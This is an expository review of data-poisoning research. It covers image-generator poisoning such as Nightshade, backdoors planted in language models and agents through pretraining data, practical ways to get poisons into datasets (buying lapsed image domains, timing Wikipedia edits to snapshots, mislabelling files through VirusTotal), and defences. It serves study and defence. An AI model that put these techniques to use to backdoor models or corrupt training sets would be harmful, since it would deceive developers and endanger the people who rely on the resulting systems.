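### Nightshade and the poisoning of concepts

A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion learns from captioned pictures to generate a picture from a written prompt. It doesn't assign labels, so an attacker has to target something else. Nightshade (Shan et al., 2024) targets a concept. A model trained on its poisons should respond to "dog", for example, with pictures that look like cats.

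*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how the attacker makes the poisons. She starts with a picture of a dog and uses an image generator to produce a picture of a cat. She then alters the dog picture to bring its features close to the cat's, while limiting the visible changes. This is essentially a feature collision with the cat in place of the target, using the kind of features the generator learns from. People and ordinary classifiers still recognise a dog, and the word "dog" in the caption is correct, so the poison is clean-label. During training, however, the model associates the word with features close to a cat's.

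Shan and colleagues reported that fewer than 100 poisoned samples could corrupt the response to one prompt in SDXL, a large version of Stable Diffusion. They attribute the low number to how few training pictures concern any one concept, since the poisoned samples compete only with those. But they tested SDXL by continuing the training of a finished model, so the poisoned samples weren't mixed into all the pictures on which it originally trained. The result therefore doesn't show how many an attacker would need if training started from random weights.

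Poisoning "dog" also makes the model worse at "puppy" and "wolf", because related words have similar embeddings. This helps an attacker who wants to block a whole subject, since people can't avoid the damage by rewording the prompt. By the standard of the earlier attacks, this wider damage is a side effect, and it makes the poisoning easier to notice.

Shan and colleagues proposed Nightshade as a tool for artists and other owners of pictures, who cannot enforce a request that companies not train on their work. If enough of them poison their pictures, training without permission becomes risky. Glaze, a related tool, is instead meant to stop people from fine-tuning a model to copy one artist's style.

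### Removing the perturbations

Both tools are public, so a company that wants to train on protected pictures can make as many examples as it likes. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used such examples to train a system that recognises the pattern the tools add and subtracts it from the picture. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and raised no false alarms on ordinary ones. It also worked against Glaze and other tools, and a single model could handle several kinds of perturbation.

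If the company discards the flagged pictures, the artist's work stays out of the training set, as she wanted, but if it cleans them and trains on the result, Nightshade has failed. A redesigned tool might escape detection for a while, but as long as it is public, others can train a new detector on its output.

*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that ordinary image-editing models are enough for removal, without a specially trained system. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) had already reported something similar for Glaze. After the paper's main tests, Glaze's developers released version 2.0, with more visible perturbations. The researchers tested it on one artist's work and found that it protected no better against someone who added noise to the pictures and then upscaled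 them. Glaze's failure doesn't by itself imply that Nightshade fails too.

Other attacks on image generators also avoid a fixed trigger. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) poisons a model so that it puts a company's logo into pictures when the prompt doesn't mention it. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an indirect attack that poisons an automatic captioning model. Anyone who uses its captions to train an image generator then passes the errors on, without the attacker changing any pictures in the generator's training set.

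### Models that answer questions about pictures

Current *vision-language models* take a picture and a question and reply in text. Their developers usually fine-tune them on far smaller datasets than CLIP's, so poisons can make up a larger share of the data. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes Shadowcast, an attack that uses the model's own image network to add slight noise to pictures and pairs them with texts the attacker chooses. The fine-tuned model then gives wrong answers about unaltered pictures. According to the survey, the attack works across several models and still works after the poisons are compressed.

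*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) compared its new attack with Shadowcast and three other earlier attacks in a captioning test. The new attack succeeded 69.7% of the time, and the earlier ones 47–49%. The researchers also tried a much cruder method, replacing a word such as "cat" in the training captions with an unrelated one. This succeeded almost every time, so attackers who controlled the text again had no need to make elaborate changes to the pictures.

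The newest attack targets a later stage of training. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers show a model two answers to the same question and train it to favour the one marked as better. *DPOison-VL* (October 2026) poisons these pairs to attack Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. In its published examples, the model answers correctly about clean pictures of the target subject before the poisoned training and gives the attacker's answer afterwards. Its answers about pictures of the other subject stay correct. None of the test pictures appeared in training, so the attack, unlike the false captions for CLIP, doesn't depend on memorising one image.

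## Language models and the number of poisoned documents

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, rather than sorting its input into classes. An attacker may want the model to give a wrong answer on one subject, for example to recommend one car maker over its rival no matter who asks. This is a triggerless attack, the closest equivalent to an attack on a single unaltered image. The attacker may instead plant a backdoor that is triggered by a phrase in the prompt. The widely repeated finding that 250 documents can poison a model of any size is about backdoors.

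Developers first *pretrain* a model on a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. They then turn it into a chatbot with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) on example answers, often followed by DPO. In most of these experiments, the attacker can add text to the pretraining data but cannot access the later stages, and ρ is her share of the tokens. Pretraining text has no labels for anyone to check, so she can repeatedly write out the behaviour she wants. *Winter Soldier* is an exception because it teaches a model responses to prompts that never appear in the training text.

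### False beliefs without a trigger

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. They chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc or Mount Everest is taller. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, each with one answer favouring the attacker's choice and one favouring the alternative. The researchers put 40 of the questions into the training data as short dialogues with the attacker's answers and kept ten for testing. The poison fraction was 0.1%.

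An attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the alternative. After SFT and DPO on clean data, the poisoned models still favoured the attacker's answer more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. One 7-billion-parameter model wrote that Texas is slightly smaller than California, with made-up areas for both.

It is easier to make a model prefer one of two prepared answers than to make it generate the false claim on its own, because a small change in probability can reverse the preference. The attacker also used a lot of text. At ρ = 0.1%, she contributes 100 million tokens, or a million per pair even if all 100 pairs were used to poison one model. Forty short dialogues contain only a few thousand tokens, so the model must have been trained on each dialogue hundreds of times.

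Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, repeated the test on smaller models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They used three of the product pairs, including Boeing and Airbus, and poisoned each model with only one pair. Clean models preferred the attacker's product on slightly more than half of the test questions. Pretraining with ρ = 0.1% raised this to 71–74% at every model size.

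At ρ = 0.001%, the rate rose by 3 percentage points in the smallest model and by 11 in the largest. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the larger models trained on more text and, at the same ρ, on more poisoned tokens. Multiplying the number of training tokens by ρ gives the number of poisoned tokens in each run, and the table compares runs with similar numbers. All shifts are in percentage points relative to a clean model of the same size.

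| Parameters | ρ | Poisoned tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 0.26 million | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 0.28 million | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 | 2.7 |

When the number of poisoned tokens was about the same, a tenfold difference in the poisoned share ρ changed the shift after pretraining by less than 2 points. This suggests that the number of poisons matters more than their share, though the models also differ in size. Graf and colleagues did not make this comparison themselves.

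Clean SFT removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At ρ = 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest kept 14%, or 2.6 points. The test had 20 questions for each of three product pairs, so 2.6 points is fewer than two questions and could be chance. Zhang and colleagues had found a lasting effect in models up to five times as large, even after DPO. The two groups' different fine-tuning data may explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested this directly.

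Alber and colleagues planted false medical claims in a popular training dataset and found that even a small amount could produce harmful models, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US patient-safety agency. NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, puts the smallest effective share at 0.001% of the training data. It calls the increase in the risk of medical harm significant but does not give its size. Carew, a physician who reviewed the study, considers its reliance on a single training dataset a significant limitation.

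As with Nightshade, the poisoned examples compete mainly with other examples on the same subject, so a share of 0.001% understates the attacker's influence. However, accurate medical writing contradicts the attacker's claims, while little ordinary web text contradicts a preference for Boeing.

### Gibberish after a trigger phrase

Zhang and colleagues also planted backdoors, including a *denial-of-service* attack in which the trigger makes the model write gibberish. At ρ = 0.1%, the trigger produced gibberish in up to 100% of answers, even after SFT and DPO. The attack still clearly worked at ρ = 0.001%, or about a million tokens. All the models were trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment couldn't show whether an attacker would need more poisoned documents for a model trained on more data.

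Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount of text, which gave eight combinations of model and dataset, with datasets ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and repeated every setting three times, for a total of 72 models.

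Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The average document came to 1,680 tokens. For 250 documents and the largest model, this gives

> 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens
>
> ρ = 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016 = 0.00016%

The 600-million-parameter model was usually trained on 12 billion tokens, and the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of them. If success depended on the poisoned share of the training data, the attack should have been far weaker on the largest model, where that share was smaller.

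Souly and colleagues did not measure an attack success rate here. They had each model continue 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the *perplexity* of the results:

> perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p_i)

Here p_i is the probability of the i-th of n tokens, given the text before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Perplexity is low for fluent text and very high for random tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50, an increase they had found to correspond to noticeably damaged text.

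The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The increases are averages over the test passages, so they don't measure how often the trigger produces gibberish.

### Number or share

Three document counts are too few to show that the required number is constant. If the attack required 110 documents on the smallest model and 240 on the largest, it would still have failed with 100 and succeeded with 250 on both. The training curves are better evidence. After training on the same number of poisoned documents, models of different sizes showed similar increases in perplexity, although the larger models had trained on far more clean text by then. The curves matched most closely in the runs with 500 documents.

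The match could also have come from two opposing effects, since extra clean text might weaken the backdoor while larger models learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their runs with half and double the usual data separate the two effects, but only for the smaller models and over a fourfold range of data.

The researchers therefore ran further tests on Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, resuming its pretraining from the halfway point. They planted a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. They varied ρ from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The attack needed more examples when they were packed densely into the same batches. The researchers suggest that a model must be trained on poisoned data for a certain number of steps, and that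 packing many poisoned examples into one step wastes some of them.

In another test, Pythia was given batches made up entirely of poisoned documents at three points in its original training. The backdoor worked well after four batches each time, whether the model had trained on 35,000 or 142,000 clean batches before them.

Fine-tuning showed much the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo so that a trigger would make them comply with requests they normally refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisons required. For a language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 90 poisons gave a success rate above 80% at every dataset size. The researchers fitted a formula to these results, with β for the number of poisons and n for the total number of examples:

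> success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives β = 32 when n is 1,000 and β = 37 when n is 100,000. Both are below the numbers needed, probably because the printed constants are rounded. The formula still shows how weakly β depends on n, since multiplying the data by 100 adds only about five poisons. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit equally well, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

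The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on the victim's training settings. With 1,000 training examples in total, attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo needed 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at the lowest learning rate (the size of the training steps), but only 20 at a rate 16 times higher.

Clean data probably has a weak effect because a rare trigger phrase hardly ever appears in it. Clean documents then contain no examples of the correct response to the trigger, and they can weaken the backdoor only by gradually changing the weights as the model learns other things. Correctly labelled pictures do directly counteract clean-label attacks on images, which may be why some of these attacks became much weaker when Schwarzschild and colleagues enlarged the training set at a fixed ρ.

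The share of poisons does matter for a model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on text with larger shares of random corruption and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. They found approximately

> Δ ≈ C · ρ^a

where C and a depend on the model and the length of training. This is damage of the indiscriminate kind, and Halder and colleagues did not test whether any targeted attack worked. Their result is therefore compatible with a near-constant number of poisons for a backdoor. An attacker can plant a backdoor with so small a share that the model's general performance barely changes.

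### Can 250 documents corrupt any model?

Davies and Gal (2025), two of the researchers who worked with Souly, wrote in a summary that 250 documents can produce a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". heise online's *Data Poison in LLMs* stated in its headline that a fixed number of poisoned documents suffices for an attack. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, also makes the general claim that success depends on the number of poisons.

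The experiments support the narrower claim that 250 documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters write gibberish after a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also points out that the leading models are much larger and that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data. Souly and colleagues themselves call for research on whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned documents.

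Their own results suggest that the number of poisoned documents needed varies with the behaviour and the training conditions. Each Pythia batch contained 1,024 examples, so the four fully poisoned batches that taught the model to switch languages contained about 4,000. That is far above 250, though it is not the minimum, because dense batches waste poisoned examples.

Fine-tuning experiments on agents (models that can use software tools as well as write text) also required more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-4B 161 times to plant a backdoor that makes it issue hidden tool calls. They counted the backdoor as installed if its success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90%, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

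These runs support the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, because adding clean examples did not protect the model. But the runs varied the clean data only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples. Close to the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. Clean examples also helped the attacker. Without enough of them, the model misbehaved even when the trigger was absent, which made the backdoor easy to detect.

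The largest step towards a realistic test came in October 2026, with *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by Hu, Hu and colleagues. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer, using only clean data for SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

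At ρ = 0.1%, the success rate after all this training depended heavily on the kind of trigger:

| Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that occurs naturally in the agent's work | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string of characters | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. This measure suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it gives much higher rates than a single attempt would. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the rate over 32 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)³², so a rate of 92.7% could correspond to a success rate of only about 8% per attempt.

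A poison fraction of 0.1% means 100 million tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Even so, the rare trigger worked on only about a tenth of the prompts for the largest model. Hu and colleagues report that some attacks on this model still succeeded at ρ = 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the total in the 250 documents. A small amount of poison can therefore sometimes teach a model a complex behaviour, but much less reliably than it teaches a model to produce gibberish.

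All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so these tests can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They do show that larger models were more vulnerable when both stayed the same. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for product preferences, which faded more in larger models during SFT. Results on backdoors therefore may not apply to false beliefs.

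### What later training removes

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor from 250 documents survives the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues had shown that a gibberish backdoor can survive such training (SFT and DPO), but they used at least a million poisoned tokens, more than twice as many as in the 250 documents. Another of their backdoors, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive. The trigger still changed the model's answers, but often made them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the intended behaviour.

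Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly lowered the success rate of the language-switching backdoor. They also fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 such examples reduced the success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. This test favours the developer, because the examples directly discourage answering in German. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor may have no examples that oppose it so directly.

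The results on DPO also conflict. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of the SFT data for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model produced a backdoor with a success rate above 90%, and that clean DPO then deactivated it. In Hu and colleagues' tests, DPO made almost no difference. With the naturally occurring trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after SFT and 91.3% after DPO.

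Hu and colleagues planted their backdoor during pretraining, and their DPO data dealt with the safety of chatbot answers, not running commands. Either difference could explain why the backdoor survived. If the content of the data explains it, a victim can't rely on clean training to remove a behaviour that the clean examples don't cover.

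## Getting poisoned examples into real training sets

Nearly all the experiments described so far started with the poisons already in the training data. In 2023, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Carlini and eight colleagues, described two ways an attacker could get poisons into datasets that developers were using at the time. The attacker could buy expired web domains that the datasets still listed as image sources, or edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot. The researchers measured how exposed the datasets were to both attacks without carrying out either, and poisoned only their own copy of LAION-400M.

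### Pictures on lapsed domains

Collections such as LAION-400M are too large to hand out as files, and many of the pictures are private or under copyright. The maintainers instead publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. The pictures at those addresses can later change without any change to the list. If the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses.

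The researchers checked which domains in ten datasets had expired and what they would cost. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or in COYO-700M, a similar list of 747 million pictures (about 75,000). Older lists were more exposed, since more of their domains had expired. In FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity faces from 2014, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.61% of the pictures. Even a new list could be exposed, since domains can expire while it is being compiled. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to collect, and by the day of its release 0.1% of its pictures were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000.

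Since the captions are fixed, an attacker needs pictures whose captions already suit the attack. The test on LAION-400M used only captions from domains that someone could buy for $1,000 in total, and attacks with 1,000 poisoned pictures succeeded 60% of the time. A second attack under the same limits tried to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a chosen picture as indecent, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

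Buying a domain affects only people who download the pictures afterwards. To count these downloads, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and recorded the requests, answering each with a "not found" error. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on those domains and at least half of its requests there were for those pictures. By this strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

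The researchers proposed using a *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes. The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, have since published hashes of their pictures. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they recorded.

The hash check protects users from replaced pictures, but it can also discard much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million original pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. The check would discard the other 1.8 million, though nearly all of them are probably harmless, since websites often resize or re-encode pictures. Looser hashes ignore small changes, but an attacker can design a picture to fool them.

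A hash also can't detect a replacement made before the hash was calculated. Nobody had saved LAION-400M's original image files, so its hashes presumably come from a later download, and any poisoned images already in that download would pass the check. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia doesn't allow automated copying of its live site, so developers train language models on the complete copies, or snapshots, that it publishes twice a month. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes, but roughly a third of the corrections take more than an hour. If Wikipedia takes a snapshot before an editor removes a false statement, the statement stays in that snapshot permanently.

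In 2022, Wikipedia's snapshot process went through articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, taking nearly a day. The researchers could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. They used these predictions and 18 months of editing records to estimate that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in a snapshot.

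"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. That would require editing every article, and the paper acknowledges that limits on editing and bans would probably stop an attacker well before then. The figure is more useful as the chance that a single malicious edit ends up in a snapshot. In the experiments on language models, even a backdoor that only makes the model produce gibberish needed more than 100 poisoned documents, and 250 were enough. To get 250 into one snapshot at a 6.5% success rate, an attacker would have to edit about 3,800 articles within a day, which editors would surely notice. The attacker might do better by trying repeatedly on a few articles, which the estimate doesn't account for, or by adding false statements that nobody recognises as false.

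The estimated poisoning rate was higher than for English in 22 of the 35 other Wikipedia language editions examined, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Multilingual models also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English models do.

The researchers suggested copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so a malicious edit made at a random time would miss the snapshot in about 90% of cases. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots. Neither remedy would help with general web collections such as Common Crawl, which have no editors to correct them.

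### How many pictures one website supplies

Some developers build an image dataset by searching the web for each class name. To see how much of such a dataset could come from one source, Schwarzschild and colleagues entered the ten CIFAR-10 class names into Google Images and counted the sources of the first 100 results for each. The largest source for each class supplied between five images (frogs) and 14 (dogs).

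In a ten-class dataset built from these results, the largest source for a class would supply 0.5–1.4% of all the pictures. This is close to the ρ = 1% used in most CIFAR-10 experiments, so that figure is less unrealistic than it may seem. With 1,000 classes, however, an attacker who controlled 10% of one class would control 0.01% of the dataset. Gradient matching needed five times that share for its 80% success rate on ImageNet.

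The count shows which websites host the pictures, but not who can alter them. A stock-photo site might supply nine of the ships without any of its photographers controlling more than one. But an attacker could upload pictures to several sites. Her pictures would also need to rank highly in the search results, which the study didn't test.

Human reviewers might not notice poisons once they are in the collection. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected poisons from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the poisons with altered content but correct labels.

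### Malware detectors that learn from antivirus labels

Developers of malware detectors need labels for hundreds of thousands of files, and many take them from antivirus products, often through VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with more than 70 of them. Anyone can submit a file to VirusTotal, so an attacker has an obvious way to offer poisoned files to people who collect training data, although she is unlikely to know much about their detectors.

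Suciu and colleagues studied attackers with partial knowledge and control in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018). They designed a targeted attack called StingRay and found it effective on four real-world classification tasks, even for several kinds of weaker attackers. They also found that an earlier evasion attack was less effective once they accounted for more of a real attacker's limits.

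*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the detector. It exploits a difference between antivirus products, which often look for specific sequences of bytes, and learned detectors, which classify files by broader features. Changing a few bytes can reverse the antivirus verdict while leaving those features almost the same. The attacker alters copies of a malicious program so that antivirus products label them harmless, then submits the copies. A detector trained on these copies and their labels learns to classify the original program as harmless too.

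This is similar to adding a mislabelled copy of the target, except that the attacker gets someone else to supply the false label. She can also do the reverse and make antivirus products flag altered copies of a harmless program. Detectors trained on those copies would then block the original, which could damage the company that sells it.

Yang, Wang and colleagues tested eight detectors using 241,070 Windows files, most of them for training. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets and added 5 to 100 poisons for each. The labels came either from Microsoft Defender alone or from 13 antivirus products. With the 13 products, a file counted as harmless only if all of them agreed. The table gives the average success rate over all targets and detectors.

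| Poisons per target | ρ per target | ρ for all 60 targets | Success, Defender labels | Success, 13 products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 64.58% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 79.79% | 70.42% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 90.63% | 82.08% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 94.79% | 83.33% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 97.92% | 92.08% |

The paper's summary reports 92.08% success with a poison fraction of 0.06% per target. But the training set contained the poisons for all 60 targets, and those made for one malicious program may have helped the attacks on others. The researchers also ran separate attacks on the WannaCry ransomware and the main program of Kaspersky's antivirus software. With the largest number of poisons, all eight detectors misclassified both programs, so an attack can work without poisons made for other targets, although two programs are a small sample. The detectors'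 performance on other files hardly changed.

The researchers then submitted altered versions of the 60 targets to VirusTotal. On average, 26 products flagged the altered harmless programs, whereas none had flagged the originals. People who build datasets commonly treat about ten detections as proof of malware, so they would label these files as malware. For the malicious programs, the average fell from 52 detections to 29, still far too many for a harmless label. The test confirms that an attacker can get harmless software labelled as malware on a real service, but not the reverse.

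The study did not test whether submitted files reach anyone's training set. Removing near-duplicates might discard most of the poisons, since all those for one target are variants of the same file. Rescanning files after antivirus companies update their products could also correct some labels. Yang, Wang and colleagues recommend limiting near-identical files and recording where each file came from. They also suggest running a file in isolation, or having a person examine it, when antivirus products disagree.

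### Known attempts to spoil training data

Several groups now openly try to damage AI models through their training data, mostly without a specific target. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project launched in January 2026 that asks website owners to hide links to faulty code in their pages. Its organisers hope AI companies will collect the code and train on it. An unnamed source told *The Register* that the project's members work for major US AI companies. It was unclear how many websites would take part, or whether AI companies would filter the code out.

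AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses similar methods. According to the article, coordinated groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The claim was about one chosen subject, but it isn't evidence of a poisoned model, because search summaries draw on web pages found at the time of the question and could have repeated the claim without any model having trained on it.

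TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that commercial chatbots are hard to poison because their developers filter and review the data. It describes systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies as more attractive targets because they often learn from narrower datasets with fewer checks. None of these articles reports a confirmed case of targeted poisoning in a deployed model, and no such case appears to be publicly known.

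The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a model's owner may never notice a successful targeted attack. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* reports one of the few direct searches for an attack. The researchers looked for domains whose owners and pictures had both changed since a dataset's release. Among the Conceptual Captions domains with more than ten pictures, they found one real match, which belonged to a domain reseller showing advertisements.

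They found no malicious domain in LAION-400M either, but that search was much less thorough. By August 2022, about 183 million of the dataset's pictures had changed, across 4.2 million domains. They examined a few thousand of those domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures. An attacker who had replaced 1,000 pictures on a few smaller domains could easily have escaped notice.

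## How attacks fare when the victim defends itself

In most poisoning experiments, the victim trains on the data without screening it. A victim can instead remove suspicious examples, limit how much any one example changes the weights, or change the training so that poisons lose their effect. These defences usually make the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. Many published results come from attacks designed for an undefended victim, so they are weak evidence of how well a defence works against an attacker who knows about it.

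### Removing images that disagree with their neighbours

A feature collision places a poisoned frog image among airplanes in feature space, so its label differs from those around it. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses this mismatch to filter the training set. For each training image, the victim finds the k nearest images in feature space and discards the image if its label is not the most common among them.

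Suppose five poisoned frogs surround one airplane. With k = 3, a poison's nearest neighbours may all be other poisons, so the filter keeps it. With k = 11, at most four neighbours can be other poisons and the remaining seven are probably airplanes, so the filter removes the poison. The victim doesn't know how many poisons there are, but Peri and colleagues got good results with any k between the number of images per class and twice that number. Much larger values discarded too many clean images.

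Tests of the filter used only sets of poisons that had already succeeded against an undefended victim. The filter caught 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons and all 510 Convex Polytope poisons, and every attack failed. It also discarded 0.6% of the clean images in the feature-collision test and 4.3% in the Convex Polytope test. Accuracy stayed at about 75% and 94% respectively, roughly what the same networks reach without a filter.

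Convex Polytope was easy to disrupt, however. Removing 10% of the images at random stopped about a third of its attacks. Each attack used only five poisons, and random removal at that rate removes at least one of them 41% of the time. The filter also became less reliable when the target's class was much smaller than the others, until the researchers balanced the classes by copying images.

Neither attack tried to evade the filter. Peri and colleagues called for adaptive attacks to test it, and warned that it may work less well on poisons that don't cluster in feature space as these do.

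*Witches' Brew*, which introduced gradient matching, tested its poisons against a filter that discards outliers, with ρ = 4% and ε = 16. The filter removed 500 images, of which 248 were poisons, compared with an expected 200 for random removal. The paper concluded that filtering was close to guessing because the poisons' features were distributed like those of clean images. The test was hard on the filter, though, since the 2,000 poisons made up 40% of their class, and a group that large can hardly consist of outliers.

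### Comparing images with a few verified ones

Han and colleagues assume that the victim has examined a few training images closely enough to know whether they are poisoned. Their defence, SAGE, uses 22 such images for CIFAR-10: two clean ones from each class and two confirmed poisons. A feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100 turns each image into features z. The estimated probability that image i is a poison is then

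> v̂_i = Σ_j exp(τ · sim(z_i, z_j)) · v_j / Σ_j exp(τ · sim(z_i, z_j))

The sums run over the verified images, v_j is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and sim is the cosine similarity between two sets of features. A larger τ gives more weight to the closest images. The victim discards an image if the result is at least 0.5.

With τ = 13, the formula gives 0.78 for a picture of a dog whose cosine is 0.9 with both verified poisons, 0.8 with the two clean dogs and 0.4 with the other 18 images, so the victim discards the picture. If all 22 cosines were equal, it would give 2/22, or 0.09. The victim fits no weights to the 22 images, which avoids the overfitting that would ruin an ordinary classifier trained on so few.

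On CIFAR-10, the defense SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisons from feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching. It discarded no more than 2% of the training set, and at most 5% of the attacks still succeeded. On TinyImageNet it found only half of the poisons. Bullseye Polytope's success rate there fell from 30% to 10% (from six successes to two in 20 trials), which could be chance.

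The two confirmed poisons are hard to obtain. With ρ = 1%, a victim who checks images at random has to examine about 200 on average to find two, and professional annotators usually fail to recognise poisons of this kind. SAGE therefore best suits a victim who has already discovered an attack and wants to find the remaining poisons. Han and colleagues also found that when the clean images SAGE uses weren't balanced across the classes, it discarded 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

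### Clipping gradients and adding noise

A network that already fits its clean data has small gradients on clean examples and large ones on new poisons. In one run, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, measured poison gradients 7.46 times as long as clean ones. They tried to remove this advantage with DP-SGD, a training method designed to protect the privacy of people in the training data. It shortens any example's gradient g that is longer than a limit C:

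> g ← g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

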